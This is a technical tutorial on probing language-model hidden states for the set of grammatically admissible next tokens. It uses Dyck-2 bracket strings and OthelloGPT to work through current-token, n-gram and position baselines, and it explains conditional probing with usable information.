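# Baselines and control tasks for probes that decode which next tokens are admissible

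## Admissible next tokens, probes, and what a high score can mean

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Much of the text people ask these models to write must follow strict rules. A JSON file has to close every brace it opens, a Java program has to parse, and the record of a chess game may contain only legal moves. At each point in such a text, the rules allow some next tokens and exclude the rest. The model learns from examples and nobody programs these rules into it, so it is an open question in each case whether the model determines which tokens the rules allow or relies on a rougher heuristic.

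A probe is a small model, sometimes just a linear map, that learns to predict a property of the text from the internal activations of a larger model whose weights stay frozen. Here the property is the set of tokens that the rules allow next. Even if the probe gets that set right nearly everywhere, the larger model may not keep track of the rules. The probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, and it may have learned to work out the allowed tokens from something much simpler in the activations, such as the identity of the last token or two. Baselines and control tasks are meant to distinguish these cases, and they require an exact statement of what the probe has to predict.

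### The admissible set

Call the tokens that the model has read so far the *prefix*, written x. The *hidden state* is the vector that the model holds at one layer and one token position; researchers also call it an activation. Let L be the set of all complete strings that the rules count as valid. Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, give each candidate next symbol σ a label φ:

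φ(x, σ) = 1 if some string s exists such that xσs is in L, and 0 otherwise.

The string s may be empty. The *admissible set* A(x) contains every σ with φ(x, σ) = 1, and it also contains a special token END exactly when x is already a complete valid string, i.e. when x is in L. Alpay and Senturk (2026) treat END as a token in this way in *Attention Meets Reachability*, while Bhattamishra and colleagues give the same information as a separate yes-or-no label on the prefix.

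The definition mentions only L, so two grammars that generate the same strings yield the same admissible set after every prefix, as Alpay and Senturk prove. In one example, they write two grammars for the language of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, and compile each into a recogniser, a machine that reads a string and decides whether it is valid. The recognisers have 8 and 15 control states but give identical sets after every prefix. Even a perfect readout of A(x) therefore doesn't show which grammar, if any, the model's internal computation resembles.

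### Where the labels come from

Software that computes admissible sets already exists for *grammar-constrained decoding*, in which a checker determines, before each token that the model writes, which tokens would keep the output valid, and blocks the rest. As above, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, count a token as valid if the text with that token appended is the beginning of some string in L. In their checker, a lexer groups characters into the units of the grammar, called terminals, such as a number, a keyword or a bracket. A parser then consumes the terminals and keeps a stack that records which constructions are unfinished. The lexer's state and the parser's stack together determine the whole admissible set.

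The naive way to label a position is to try every token in the vocabulary and see whether the parser accepts it. This is slow because it must be repeated at every position of every text, and vocabularies are large. Li and colleagues give sizes of 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, 151,000 for the Qwen series and 262,000 for Gemma 3. Their method sorts the possible stacks into a finite number of classes in advance and stores one token set for each class. They report that it is up to 700 times faster than earlier methods on the grammars of programming languages. They also note that speed sometimes reduces accuracy. SynCode, an earlier tool, looks only at the first two terminals that a token might produce and therefore accepts some invalid tokens. This is tolerable in decoding, but in a probing experiment it puts wrong labels into the training and test data, so a probe could be marked wrong for a correct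 prediction.

The constraint need not be a grammar. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) observe in *GrammarRL* that the formulation covers any constraint whose admissible tokens a program can work out step by step from the prefix. For example, a chess engine can replay the moves so far and list the legal moves in the resulting position. If each move is one token, that list is the label.

Tokenizers split text into subwords by frequency rather than by grammar, so a move, keyword or bracket is often not a single token, which complicates the labels. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example from a bit-vector language with operators such as bvand, bvor and bvlshr. Suppose the model has produced "b" and then "v". No operator is complete, so the parser state is the same as before the "b". But the admissible set has changed, because "a", "l" and "o" can now follow and "x" cannot. Labels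 taken from the parser state alone would miss this change. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) addresses the problem by precomputing a table that lists, for every lexer state and token, the sequences of terminals that could result.

Subword tokens also enlarge the set. If the vocabulary contains "a", "an" and "and", then all three are admissible after "bv", because each can begin the rest of "bvand". The tokenizer might produce only one of these splits, in which case the others will be rare in the training data and the model will give them little probability, but they still count as admissible. A token can also span more than one symbol. If ")]" is a single token, it is admissible wherever a round bracket and then a square one are due to close.

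### A small bracket language

An example in which every bracket is its own token avoids these complications. Its valid strings are sequences of round and square brackets, such as "[ ]", correctly nested to any depth. This is the Dyck language with two bracket pairs, or Dyck-2. Either opener may always come next. If a bracket is open, the closer that matches the latest unclosed opener may also come next. If no bracket is open, END may also come next.

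| Prefix | Still open | Admissible set | As a vector over ( [ ) ] END |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | ( [ ) | 1 1 1 0 0 |
| | nothing | ( [ END | 1 1 0 0 1 |
| [ | [ | ( [ ] | 1 1 0 1 0 |

These three rows list every admissible set, even though the language has infinitely many prefixes and no bound on the memory needed to process them. Which set applies depends only on the type of the latest unclosed opener, or on there being none. A probe for A(x) therefore only has to distinguish three classes, and it could score perfectly even if the hidden state did not hold the whole stack of open brackets in readable form.

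The bottom two rows matter most for what follows. Both prefixes end in "( )", but their admissible sets differ because only one has an earlier opener that is still unclosed. A prefix that ends in "(" always has the admissible set in the top row, so the last token is enough to determine the set in that case.

Without a depth or length limit, a writer can always add an opener and later close everything in reverse order, so both openers are admissible everywhere. A limit can make them inadmissible. Suppose that valid strings may contain at most four brackets and the prefix is "( [". The two remaining places have to go to "]" and ")", so "]" is the only admissible next token. A labelling program that checks nesting but ignores the limit would wrongly add the two openers. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) identifies bracket languages near a depth or length limit as a case where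 locally valid tokens frequently lead to dead ends. A depth limit also makes the language easier to recognise in principle, because a fixed number of states is then enough. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven theories of what transformers can do, with bracket strings among its tasks, and lists recognition at bounded depth as easy even under the most restrictive theory.

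### Training a network to output the set

Researchers trained networks to predict admissible sets long before they probed for them. In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) credit the task to a 2001 paper by Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The networks of that period were recurrent, meaning they read one symbol at a time and updated a memory vector. Gers and Schmidhuber used a type called long short-term memory (LSTM). In a companion paper, *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages*, they applied it to strings of n a's, then n b's, then n c's.

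In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained a network to predict which symbols could come next in strings from the same language. After "a a" the next symbol may be a or b. After "a a b" it can only be b, and after "a a b b" only c. The network had one output unit for each symbol and one for the end of the string. The target was +1 for every symbol that could come next and −1 for every other, with 0 as the dividing line. A string counted as accepted only if every prediction was right. After training on strings with n up to 10, the network handled n up to 1,000 and more. It generally used two counters, one comparing the a's with the b's and the other the b's with the c's.

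Later work used bracket languages and k-hot targets, which are vectors with k entries set to 1 and the rest to 0. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) trained networks on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 52 to 100, counting a symbol as predicted if its output passed 0.5. For "( [ ] )", the targets after each symbol are the two openers plus ")", the two openers plus "]", the two openers plus ")", and the openers alone, since their version had no END symbol. Ordinary LSTMs got at most about 4% of the test strings right, while recurrent networks with an added differentiable stack averaged 99.99% in their best configuration. Bhattamishra and colleagues disputed part of this result in 2020. Their LSTMs reached 99.5% on new strings of the training lengths and 75.1% on strings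 of 52 to 100, and they tentatively attributed the difference from the earlier result to more extensive tuning.

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) ran the same test on transformers, the architecture of current language models. They trained small two-layer transformers on Dyck-2, again without END. On strings of 76 to 100 symbols, the networks predicted every set of admissible next symbols correctly for 93.34% of strings when each string began with a special start symbol, and for 14.52% when it did not. In the successful networks, attention at a closing bracket tended to go to the last unmatched opening bracket, which alone determines the set.

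All of this is evidence about what an architecture can learn when it is trained with the admissible sets as targets. Training adjusts every weight towards producing those sets, so a network that succeeds on new strings has computed them, and the remaining questions are about how it did so. Probes, by contrast, are applied to an ordinary language model, which is not trained on admissible sets. At each position, it learns to assign high probability to the one token that came next in the text. The sets are used only afterwards, as labels for the probe. If the model and probe together produce the right sets, either one may have computed them.

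Bhattamishra and colleagues combined the two practices in one study. They trained LSTMs on the sets of admissible next tokens, then trained a one-layer network to predict the depth of the stack (the number of brackets still open) from the hidden states, which it did with 100% accuracy. This network is a probe, but its target, depth, is only related to admissibility and doesn't determine it, because "(" and "[" both have depth 1 but have different sets of admissible next tokens. The researchers also predicted the individual elements of the stack, using classifiers trained alongside the LSTM. These classifiers are not probes in the sense used here, because the hidden states were not frozen during their training.

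In an earlier experiment that Suzgun and colleagues discuss, LSTMs saw a valid bracket string without its final closer and predicted the missing bracket almost perfectly. But a program that ignores nesting can do this perfectly by counting openers and closers separately for each type and picking the type whose counts do not match. Because the task does not require a stack, the LSTMs' high score could not show that they had one.

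### Three explanations of a high score

Suppose a model has learned ordinary next-token prediction on bracket strings, and a probe on its hidden states returns the correct set of admissible next tokens at nearly every position. What could explain the probe's accuracy?

The model may track the constraint. In that case, when it reads "[", it computes that the square bracket is the latest one still open and stores this fact in its hidden state, where the probe decodes it. People who train such probes usually hope to draw this conclusion. A *represented constraint* is information about the admissible set that the trained model computed and holds in its hidden state, beyond what the recent tokens give.

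Alternatively, the hidden state may just carry the recent tokens, and the probe may map them to sets of admissible next tokens. A transformer's computation at each position starts from a vector that stands for the current token, and attention can copy in the tokens just before it, so the hidden state very likely holds some of this information. The probe's training labels pair states that contain "(" with the set in the top row of the table, and a probe can learn that pairing whether or not the model uses it.

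How much a probe can learn from its labels depends on the constraint, and Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) describe two extremes. In the first, strings of N bits must have particular values at certain positions, such as a 1 in second place and a 0 in fourth. A learner given only examples marked valid or invalid needs a number of strings that grows in proportion to N. A learner given the admissible sets needs only one valid string, because the set has one member wherever the rule fixes the next bit and two everywhere else. A probe trained on these sets is practically given the rule. In the second, strings have N + 1 bits, and both values are always admissible for the first N. For the last bit, 1 is always admissible, but 0 is admissible only if the first N bits satisfy a condition, which can be very hard to learn. The sets reveal almost nothing about this condition, so a probe is unlikely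 to discover it from the labels alone. The probe can still score very well on average over positions, because the length of the prefix gives the correct answer at every position except the last.

A *same-suffix test* separates tracking from reliance on recent tokens by comparing prefixes that end alike but have different admissible sets, such as "( )" and "[ ( )". The probe cannot determine which set applies from the shared ending alone.

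The probe may also be reading the model's prediction of the next token. A model that predicts well gives most of its probability to tokens that the rules allow. It computes these probabilities from its last hidden state, so a probe on a late layer could do well by listing the tokens that the model is about to rate as likely. Hidden states do seem to carry information about probabilities. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a linear regression on the hidden states of single tokens recovered, with moderately high accuracy, the log-probability that the model had given to the text so far. That target is a score for a whole prefix, not a set of next tokens, so the result makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that any admissibility probe works this way.

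Likely and admissible are different properties, even if they often coincide. A model trained on few examples of a square bracket inside a round one will give "[" a low probability after "(", although the rules allow it. A model can also give a high probability to an inadmissible token. Alpay and Senturk construct a toy case in which the only valid strings are "a" and "ba". After "b" the only admissible token is "a", but their hypothetical model gives it a probability of 0.01 and gives a second "b" the other 0.99. A probe that followed the model's prediction would wrongly output "b", while one that read a represented constraint would output "a". Comparing the probe's answers with the model's *output distribution*, the probabilities it gives to each next token, can therefore help distinguish these two kinds of probe. The comparison is informative only at positions where the likely and admissible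 tokens differ, and there are no such positions if the model always spreads its probability over all the admissible tokens and no others.

An untrained network can help distinguish whether a probe is decoding recent tokens or the model's prediction. A copy of the model with random weights still carries information about the input tokens in its hidden states, but it hasn't learned to predict the next token.

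## Baselines that see only the current token or the last few tokens

A baseline predicts the admissible set without the computation that the probe is supposed to reveal, for example by using only the last token or the last three. If the best prediction from the last token is right at 95% of positions, a probe that also scores 95% gives no evidence that the model computed anything about the constraint. The last-token baseline matters most because the hidden state at each position starts as that token's embedding.

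### How long the current token stays readable

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the standard formula for how a transformer builds its hidden states. Each layer, or block, reads the vector at a position and adds something to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

The initial hidden state h_0 is the embedding of the current token, which the model looks up in a table. The hidden state at layer ℓ is h_0 plus everything that the first ℓ blocks have added, so the embedding remains a term in the sum at every layer. But later blocks can add vectors that cancel the embedding or are much larger than it, so it takes an experiment to find out whether a probe can still recover the token after twenty layers.

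Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested how well the current token can be recovered from the hidden states of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. They used sequences of 50 tokens, with up to about 3,000 sequences each for training and testing. At each layer, they trained a linear map from the hidden state back to the embedding of the token at that position, and measured how often the correct token ranked first. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest at roughly 40–60% of the network's depth, then partly recovered before dropping again near the final layers. A probe on a later layer may therefore have easier access to the current token than a probe on a middle layer.

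Rizwan and colleagues report these accuracies as curves. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, give figures for the lexeme, a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), which is closely related to token identity. They probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, linear probes recovered the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and lower accuracy in deeper ones. In the middle layers, accuracy was still about 0.6 to 0.9 on the full hidden state, against 0.2 to 0.4 on the outputs of the attention heads alone. The decline varied a lot between languages, and in Turkish accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25. Rare words accounted for most of the errors. Brackets, commas and keywords form a small set of very frequent tokens, so they are probably among the easier ones to recover, although Li and Subramani did not test them separately.

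A trained admissibility probe can find the current token even when the hidden state no longer lies near that token's input embedding. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) compares each hidden state with the table of input embeddings and lists the closest tokens. From the eighth layer on, the closest tokens no longer identify the input well. But this method trains nothing, so it finds the token only if the hidden state is still near the original embedding. An admissibility probe also needs less than the token's full identity. In the bracket language, it only has to distinguish "(", "[" and closers, without telling the two types of closer apart.

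The same problem arises for other properties that depend closely on the word. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may score well because the model encodes the current word's identity, since most words belong mainly to one category. Admissible sets can depend even more on the current token, because some tokens determine the set completely, as every opening bracket does in Dyck-2.

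### Five baselines

All of the lookup baselines below work in the same way and differ only in what they see. Suppose a baseline sees c, which might be the last token or the position in the string. For each value of c, it returns whichever set was most frequent with that value in the training data. If the data cover every case, the best exact-set accuracy (the share of positions at which the predicted set equals the admissible set) is

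(1/N) Σ_c max_S N(c, S)

where N is the number of positions and N(c, S) is the number at which the baseline sees c and the admissible set is S. With real data, the researcher fills in the table from the training texts and scores it on the test texts, exactly as for the probe.

The *constant guess* ignores the input and always returns the most frequent set of admissible next tokens. A probe that beats it has learned more than the overall frequencies of the sets. This baseline is very easy to beat, and researchers who report only a chance level have usually not beaten a stronger one.

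The *current-token baseline* predicts which next tokens are admissible by looking up only the last token read. A probe that beats it on new texts must use something besides that token's identity, such as earlier tokens or the position.

A *probe on the input embedding* also takes the current token as input, but as the vector h_0, and it is trained the same way as the probe on later layers. In models that add a position vector at the input, it gets the position too. With enough data, it can't do better than a lookup table with the same information, and a linear probe may do worse, because a vocabulary usually has far more tokens than the embedding has dimensions. In practice, though, similar tokens tend to have similar embeddings, so the probe can make a sensible prediction for a token missing from the training data. And since the architecture and training are the same, any gain at a later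 layer must come from the hidden states. It makes sense to report both this probe and the lookup table, and to compare the main probe with the better of the two.

*Where meaning lives* (2026) studies word meanings across ten language models. As a baseline, it runs each model on the word in isolation and gives the probe the resulting hidden state. In the other conditions, the word appears in a fixed question or in 50 sampled sentences. The isolated state depends only on the word, but it has passed through the model's layers, so it has the form of input that a probe at that depth takes. For admissible sets, the equivalent is to run the model on only the last token, or the last few, and train the probe on the resulting hidden states.

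The *n-gram baseline* looks up the last n tokens. Many combinations of tokens in the test texts never occur in training. In those cases the baseline *backs off*: it looks up the last n − 1 tokens, then the last n − 2, until it finds a combination it has seen. A probe that beats it has used something beyond those n tokens, or has generalised across combinations better than a table can. The second possibility matters more as n grows. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion different pairs, and no training set contains more than a small fraction of them often enough. A small neural network trained on the last n tokens is a fairer rival at that point, because it can learn, for example, that all variable names behave alike. (The terminology can confuse here. A "bigram model" in the usual sense counts pairs of tokens and predicts the second from the first, so it sees one token and corresponds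 to n = 1.)

The *position baseline* predicts from the number of tokens the model has read. It can't be ranked by strength against the token baselines because it uses information they don't have. A probe can beat each of these baselines separately and still rely on a combination of the current token and the position, so that combination needs its own lookup table. Position is easy to overlook because it seems unrelated to content. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem for a different target. The probe there reads the hidden state at the end of a programming task and predicts whether the program the model is about to write will be correct. Across the 444 tasks, prompt length alone predicted correctness better than chance. To control for this, each of the 2,560 dimensions of the hidden state was regressed on prompt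 length, and a second probe was trained on the residuals. This removes only the linear effect of length.

### Eight strings of two pairs

The bracket language shows how high these baselines can score. It has eight valid strings with exactly two pairs of brackets, four with the pairs side by side and four with one pair inside the other. Each string has equal weight, and the prediction is scored after every bracket, which makes 32 positions. The language itself has no length limit, so each admissible set contains both openers and can be named by its third member: ")", "]" or END.

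| String | After bracket 1 | After bracket 2 | After bracket 3 | After bracket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | ) | END | ) | END |
| [ ] | ) | END | ] | END |
| [ ] | ] | END | ) | END |
| [ ] [ ] | ] | END | ] | END |
| ( ) | ) | ) | **)** | END |
| ( [ ] ) | ) | ] | **)** | END |
| [ ] | ] | ) | **]** | END |
| [ [ ] ] | ] | ] | **]** | END |

Sixteen of the positions follow an opener, and there the current token determines the set. The other 16 follow a closer. At 12 of these, every bracket is closed and the third member of the set is END. At the remaining four, in bold, the outer bracket of a nested string is still open. The current-token baseline does best by predicting END as the third member after every closer. This rule ignores nesting but is right at 16 + 12 = 28 of the 32 positions, an exact-set accuracy of 87.5%.

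Letting the baseline see the last two tokens instead of one leaves its score at 87.5%. Over all eight strings, the ending "( )" occurs six times: four times with nothing open, once with "(" open and once with "[" open, so END is still the best answer after it.

With three tokens, the baseline's input includes the token before the inner pair. If that token is an opener, it is the one still open. If it is a closer or the start of the string, nothing is open. Each ending now determines exactly one set of admissible next tokens, so the baseline scores 100%. A probe that also scored 100% on these strings could be tracking nested brackets or looking up the answer from the last three tokens.

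A baseline that uses only position is right at 20 of the 32 positions (62.5%), mainly because every string is complete after four brackets. Adding the current token raises this to 30 of 32 (93.75%). A closing bracket in third place occurs only in nested strings, so position and current token together show that a bracket is still open but not its type, which the baseline gets right half the time. This advantage comes from the experimenter's choice to use strings of equal length.

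### Why three tokens stop being enough

In a string of balanced brackets, END is admissible after "( )" because nothing is open. After "[ ( )", the first bracket is still open, so "]" is admissible and END is not. Both prefixes end in "( )", so a baseline that sees only the last two tokens can't distinguish them. A baseline that sees the last four tokens has the same problem with "( [ ] )" and "[ ( [ ] )".

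| What the baseline sees | Two pairs (32 positions) | Three pairs (240 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Position | 62.5% | 55.0% |
| Current token | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Current token and position | 93.75% | 88.3% |
| Last two tokens | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| Last three tokens | 100% | 93.3% |
| Last four tokens | 100% | 93.3% |
| Last five tokens | 100% | 100% |

For any n, putting an opener in front of a complete string of n − 1 pairs changes which tokens are admissible next but leaves the last 2n − 2 tokens the same. A baseline therefore needs to see the last 2n − 1 tokens to be right at every position in strings of n pairs, so no fixed number of tokens is enough for the whole language.

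Short baselines remain fairly strong on long strings. If every valid string of n pairs is equally likely, 3/(n + 2) of the closers leave nothing open, which is three quarters for two pairs and three fifths for three. A current-token baseline that answers END after every closer therefore scores 1/2 + 3/(2(n + 2)), which falls to 66.7% at seven pairs. For longer strings, the better answer after a closer is that one particular type of bracket is still open, and the score rises again towards 75%. A baseline that sees only the current token therefore gets at least two thirds of the sets exactly right, even on very long strings. A probe score of 80% would mean very little, even though it would look impressive next to the constant guess.

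On the two-pair strings, the current token determines which next tokens are admissible at 28 of the 32 positions, so only the other four can distinguish a model that tracks nesting from one that doesn't. This limits what an average over all positions can show. Researchers can examine such positions directly by using same-suffix tests or by giving the probe the recent tokens as an extra input.

### Baselines in published work

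*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) is an early probing experiment with a baseline of this kind. It tested how much a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, a language model with six billion parameters, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. Its targets were individual tokens that the model would go on to produce, not sets of admissible ones. The baseline, a bigram model counted from 900,000 documents, correctly predicted the token two places ahead 20.1% of the time.

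The best method in Pal and colleagues' study, which reached more than 48% accuracy, transplanted the hidden state into another run of GPT-J, behind a short trained prompt, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Unlike an ordinary probe, it therefore used both the hidden state and what those layers had learned about which tokens follow which, neither of which is available to the bigram table. The linear models in the same study are closer to an admissibility probe. At layer 14, where the transplant method worked best, their accuracy was roughly 24–27%, depending on the length of the current token, which is only a few points above the bigram baseline. Pal and colleagues note as a limitation that they built the baseline only for the token two places ahead, so their results for the third and fourth tokens have no comparable baseline.

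Ma and Rui (2026) used a weaker baseline in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of whether language models prepare a rhyme before they write it. As a negative control, they first trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead in ordinary text, using models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They compared these probes with a unigram model, which always makes the same guess, based only on how often each token occurs in the models' own completions. Probe accuracy fell steadily as k increased, and at k = 8 it overlapped with the unigram baseline at every layer of all three models.

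They then gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line, which came about eight tokens later on average. A probe on the line break between the two lines did far better than the probe that predicted eight tokens ahead in ordinary text. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's lead over a probe on the first word of the new line grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The target is again a single future token, although the rhyme limits which words are acceptable there.

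The token at the line break is always the same, so a baseline that sees only the current token does no better than a constant guess, and the probe clearly beats it. But the word that determines the rhyme comes directly before the line break in Qwen and Llama, and one token earlier in Gemma, where a comma comes between. A baseline that sees the last two or three tokens would include the rhyme word and could learn which words tend to be rhymed with it. Ma and Rui compare positions and layers with each other but report no such baseline for the couplets. They do note that the hidden state at the line break may simply carry the identity of the rhyme word, copied there by attention. Their interventions suggest that something like this happens in most of the models. Replacing the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme made Gemma-3-27B switch to the other rhyme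 in up to 63% of cases, but had little effect on the largest Qwen and Llama models, despite the strong probe scores at that position.

Other studies use token information in ways that are easily confused with a baseline. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for an abstract rule and, as a control, a similar probe for the identity of the last visible token. The control measures how well the token can be read at each layer, whereas a baseline measures how well the token predicts the rule. A layer can encode the token perfectly even when the token doesn't help predict the rule, and the control would then wrongly suggest that token identity explains the rule probe's accuracy.

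The choice of layer can also bias a comparison. Training a probe on each of 32 layers and reporting the best test score gives the probe 32 attempts, which is an advantage over a baseline that gets one. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) avoids this bias by selecting the layer without using the test data. It compares probes for facts about places and historical figures with a word-type baseline, which ignores context.

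Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used a position baseline for OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they trained probes to predict the state of every square, which determines the legal moves but isn't the same as a list of them. Their baseline predicted the most common state of each square at each move number, counted from 60,000 games, and was right for 61.8% of squares. A linear probe for black, white and empty scored between 62.2% and 75.0% depending on the layer. At its lowest, it was barely better than the baseline, although both were nearly twice the 33% expected from guessing among three options. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, the probe reached 99.6%, which the move number can't explain.

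### A hard case: judging the Othello move just read

Recent work on OthelloGPT studies something closer to admissibility, and shows how the current token can matter even in a carefully matched experiment. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. Four discs occupy the centre at the start, leaving 60 playable squares, each represented by one token. OthelloGPT was trained on games in which both sides picked legal moves at random.

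In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a move is legal. For a list of earlier moves x and a new move σ, the label is φ(x, σ), which is the definition of admissibility for a single candidate. But the probe reads the hidden state after the model has processed σ, so the current token is the move being classified. The probe doesn't list the moves that could come next.

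Cao and colleagues took positions from 800 games, each with the legal move that was actually played. They then replaced that move with an illegal one, so the two sequences differ in exactly one token. They used three kinds of illegal move: onto an occupied square, onto an empty square where it traps nothing, and onto a square where only the opponent could legally play. One probe separated legal from illegal moves, and another separated all four classes. Both read the hidden states at layer 5, and the training and test games did not overlap.

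The two-way probe was right in 88.96% of test cases, with an AUROC of 0.9418. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score for illegality than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. The four-way probe was right in 77.60% of cases. Since the classes were equally large, always guessing the same class would score 50% on the two-way task and 25% on the four-way task. Using only the move number would do no better, because each legal move is paired with an illegal one at the same point in the same game.

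According to the appendix, the substitute was drawn uniformly from all squares that break the rule in question, while the legal move came from the much smaller set of legal squares. This procedure does not balance how often a given square appears as a legal and as an illegal move at a given stage of the game, and under the rules of Othello those frequencies differ.

The clearest example is the second move of the game, the earliest that the probes judged. Black has four possible opening moves. Each leaves White three legal replies, and across all four openings these replies fall on only six different squares. The other 54 squares are illegal at the second move in every game. A table indexed by square and move number can therefore reject all of them without using Black's opening move.

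Later in the game, the square and the move number predict legality less perfectly but still well. Players can only place discs next to existing discs, so play spreads outwards from the centre. A corner named at the fifth move is illegal, and a square beside the centre named at the fiftieth is very probably occupied and therefore illegal. As in the bracket example, the baseline has to combine the token with its position, because the square alone would be a much weaker clue. Every game in the data has exactly 60 moves, so each playable square is used once per game, and legal moves are spread almost evenly over the board. Illegal moves onto occupied squares favour the centre and those onto empty squares favour the edges, so the two patterns partly cancel out when pooled.

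Such a lookup table would be simple to build. With 60 squares and 58 move numbers, it has 3,480 cells, and the two-way probe had about 55,000 training examples, or roughly 16 per cell. Cao and colleagues don't report this baseline, nor one for the square alone or for the input embedding. They do report a measured chance level. When the probe compared two legal moves from the same position, its AUROC was 0.4875, close to the expected 0.5. This confirms that the scoring procedure doesn't favour one side, but because both moves were legal, it doesn't test whether legal and illegal moves fall on different squares.

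Without the missing baseline, we can't tell how much of the 88.96% the model's knowledge of the board explains. The results for occupied squares give reason for caution. A move onto an occupied square should be the easiest violation to detect, because it only requires checking whether the same token has appeared before. In OthelloGPT, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention layer, when the vector can hold only the last move and its place in the game, and with 98.9% accuracy directly after it. Yet occupied squares were the weakest class for Cao and colleagues' four-way probe, with an F1 score of 0.64 (F1 combines the share of such moves the probe found with the share of its detections that were correct). Their probe evidently did not make full use of what the model had computed about the board.

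A table of the squares already played would be another strong baseline, especially late in the game. Nanda and colleagues point out that as the board fills up, any given empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move. Near the end, a list of the empty squares therefore approximates the admissible set fairly well, without any information about who owns which disc.

Experimenters can remove the problem with the named square when they build the data. They can pair games in which the same square is named at the same move number, legally in one and illegally in the other, instead of comparing two different moves from one position. The table of squares and move numbers would then be right exactly half the time, and a probe would need information from earlier in the game to do better.

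## Measuring what the activation adds to the recent tokens

The simplest way to use a baseline is to subtract its score from the probe's. If a probe scores 95% and the current-token baseline scores 87.5%, the activation appears to add 7.5 points. But subtraction compares two averages and ignores which positions each predictor gets right. The activation may add nothing if both succeed on the same positions, or much more than the difference in scores if they succeed on different ones.

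Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can be misleading. On the eight strings with two pairs of brackets, the current-token baseline is right at 28 of the 32 positions, or 87.5%. One hidden state could simply copy the current token, so a probe on it would also score 87.5%, and the difference would be zero. Another could be blank after an opener but, after a closer, hold the type of the bracket that is still open, or the fact that none is, which is exactly the information the current token lacks. A probe on this second state would be right at all 16 positions after a closer and, by guessing, at half of the 16 after an opener, for a score of 75%. Subtraction gives −12.5 points and ranks this state below the copy, yet a probe given both the token and this state would be right at all 32 positions.

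Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues make the same point about parts of speech in *Conditional probing* (2021). A representation that encoded a word's part of speech only when the word's identity doesn't determine it would score below a word-identity baseline, because ambiguous words are fairly rare.

### Conditional probing

The method trains one probe on only the baseline features b, such as the last two tokens, and another on b together with the hidden state h. It then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's. Because both probes receive b, this difference doesn't rise when h repeats information in b or fall when h lacks it.

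The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct answer, averaged over positions. In the bracket language, the probe can choose among the three possible admissible sets. With a large vocabulary, it can instead give each token its own probability of being admissible, and the losses add up over the tokens. Writing V for the family of functions that the probe may learn, such as all linear maps followed by a softmax, and A for the admissible set, the smallest loss achievable from b is

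H_V(A | b) = inf_(f ∈ V) E[−log₂ f[b](A)]

and the *usable information* in h beyond the baseline is

I_V(h → A | b) = H_V(A | b) − H_V(A | b, h).

On the two-pair strings, let the baseline b be the current token. After an opener, the token determines the set and the loss is zero. After a closer, END is admissible three quarters of the time and each type of closer an eighth of the time, which gives a loss of 1.06 bits. The average over all positions is 0.53 bits. Adding the copy of the token doesn't change this average, so the copy has no usable information beyond the baseline. Adding the second state reduces the loss to zero, so that state has 0.53 bits of usable information beyond the baseline.

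The loss can also improve when accuracy does not. Giving the baseline two tokens instead of one leaves its accuracy at 87.5% but lowers its loss to 0.47 bits, because two closers in a row always mean the string is complete. With three tokens the loss is zero, so no hidden state can improve on the baseline for these strings.

Usable information depends on V, the family of probes. Suppose the second state held only whether the open bracket's type matches the closer just read, rather than the type itself. A small neural network could combine this with the token and recover all 0.53 bits. A linear probe would recover only 0.41 bits, because it could detect that a bracket is open but could not compute its type from a weighted sum of the two features. If V contains every possible function, the formula gives ordinary conditional mutual information, which doesn't account for how hard the information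 is to extract. Hewitt and colleagues point out that, by this measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text does. An estimate of usable information is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the family of probes.

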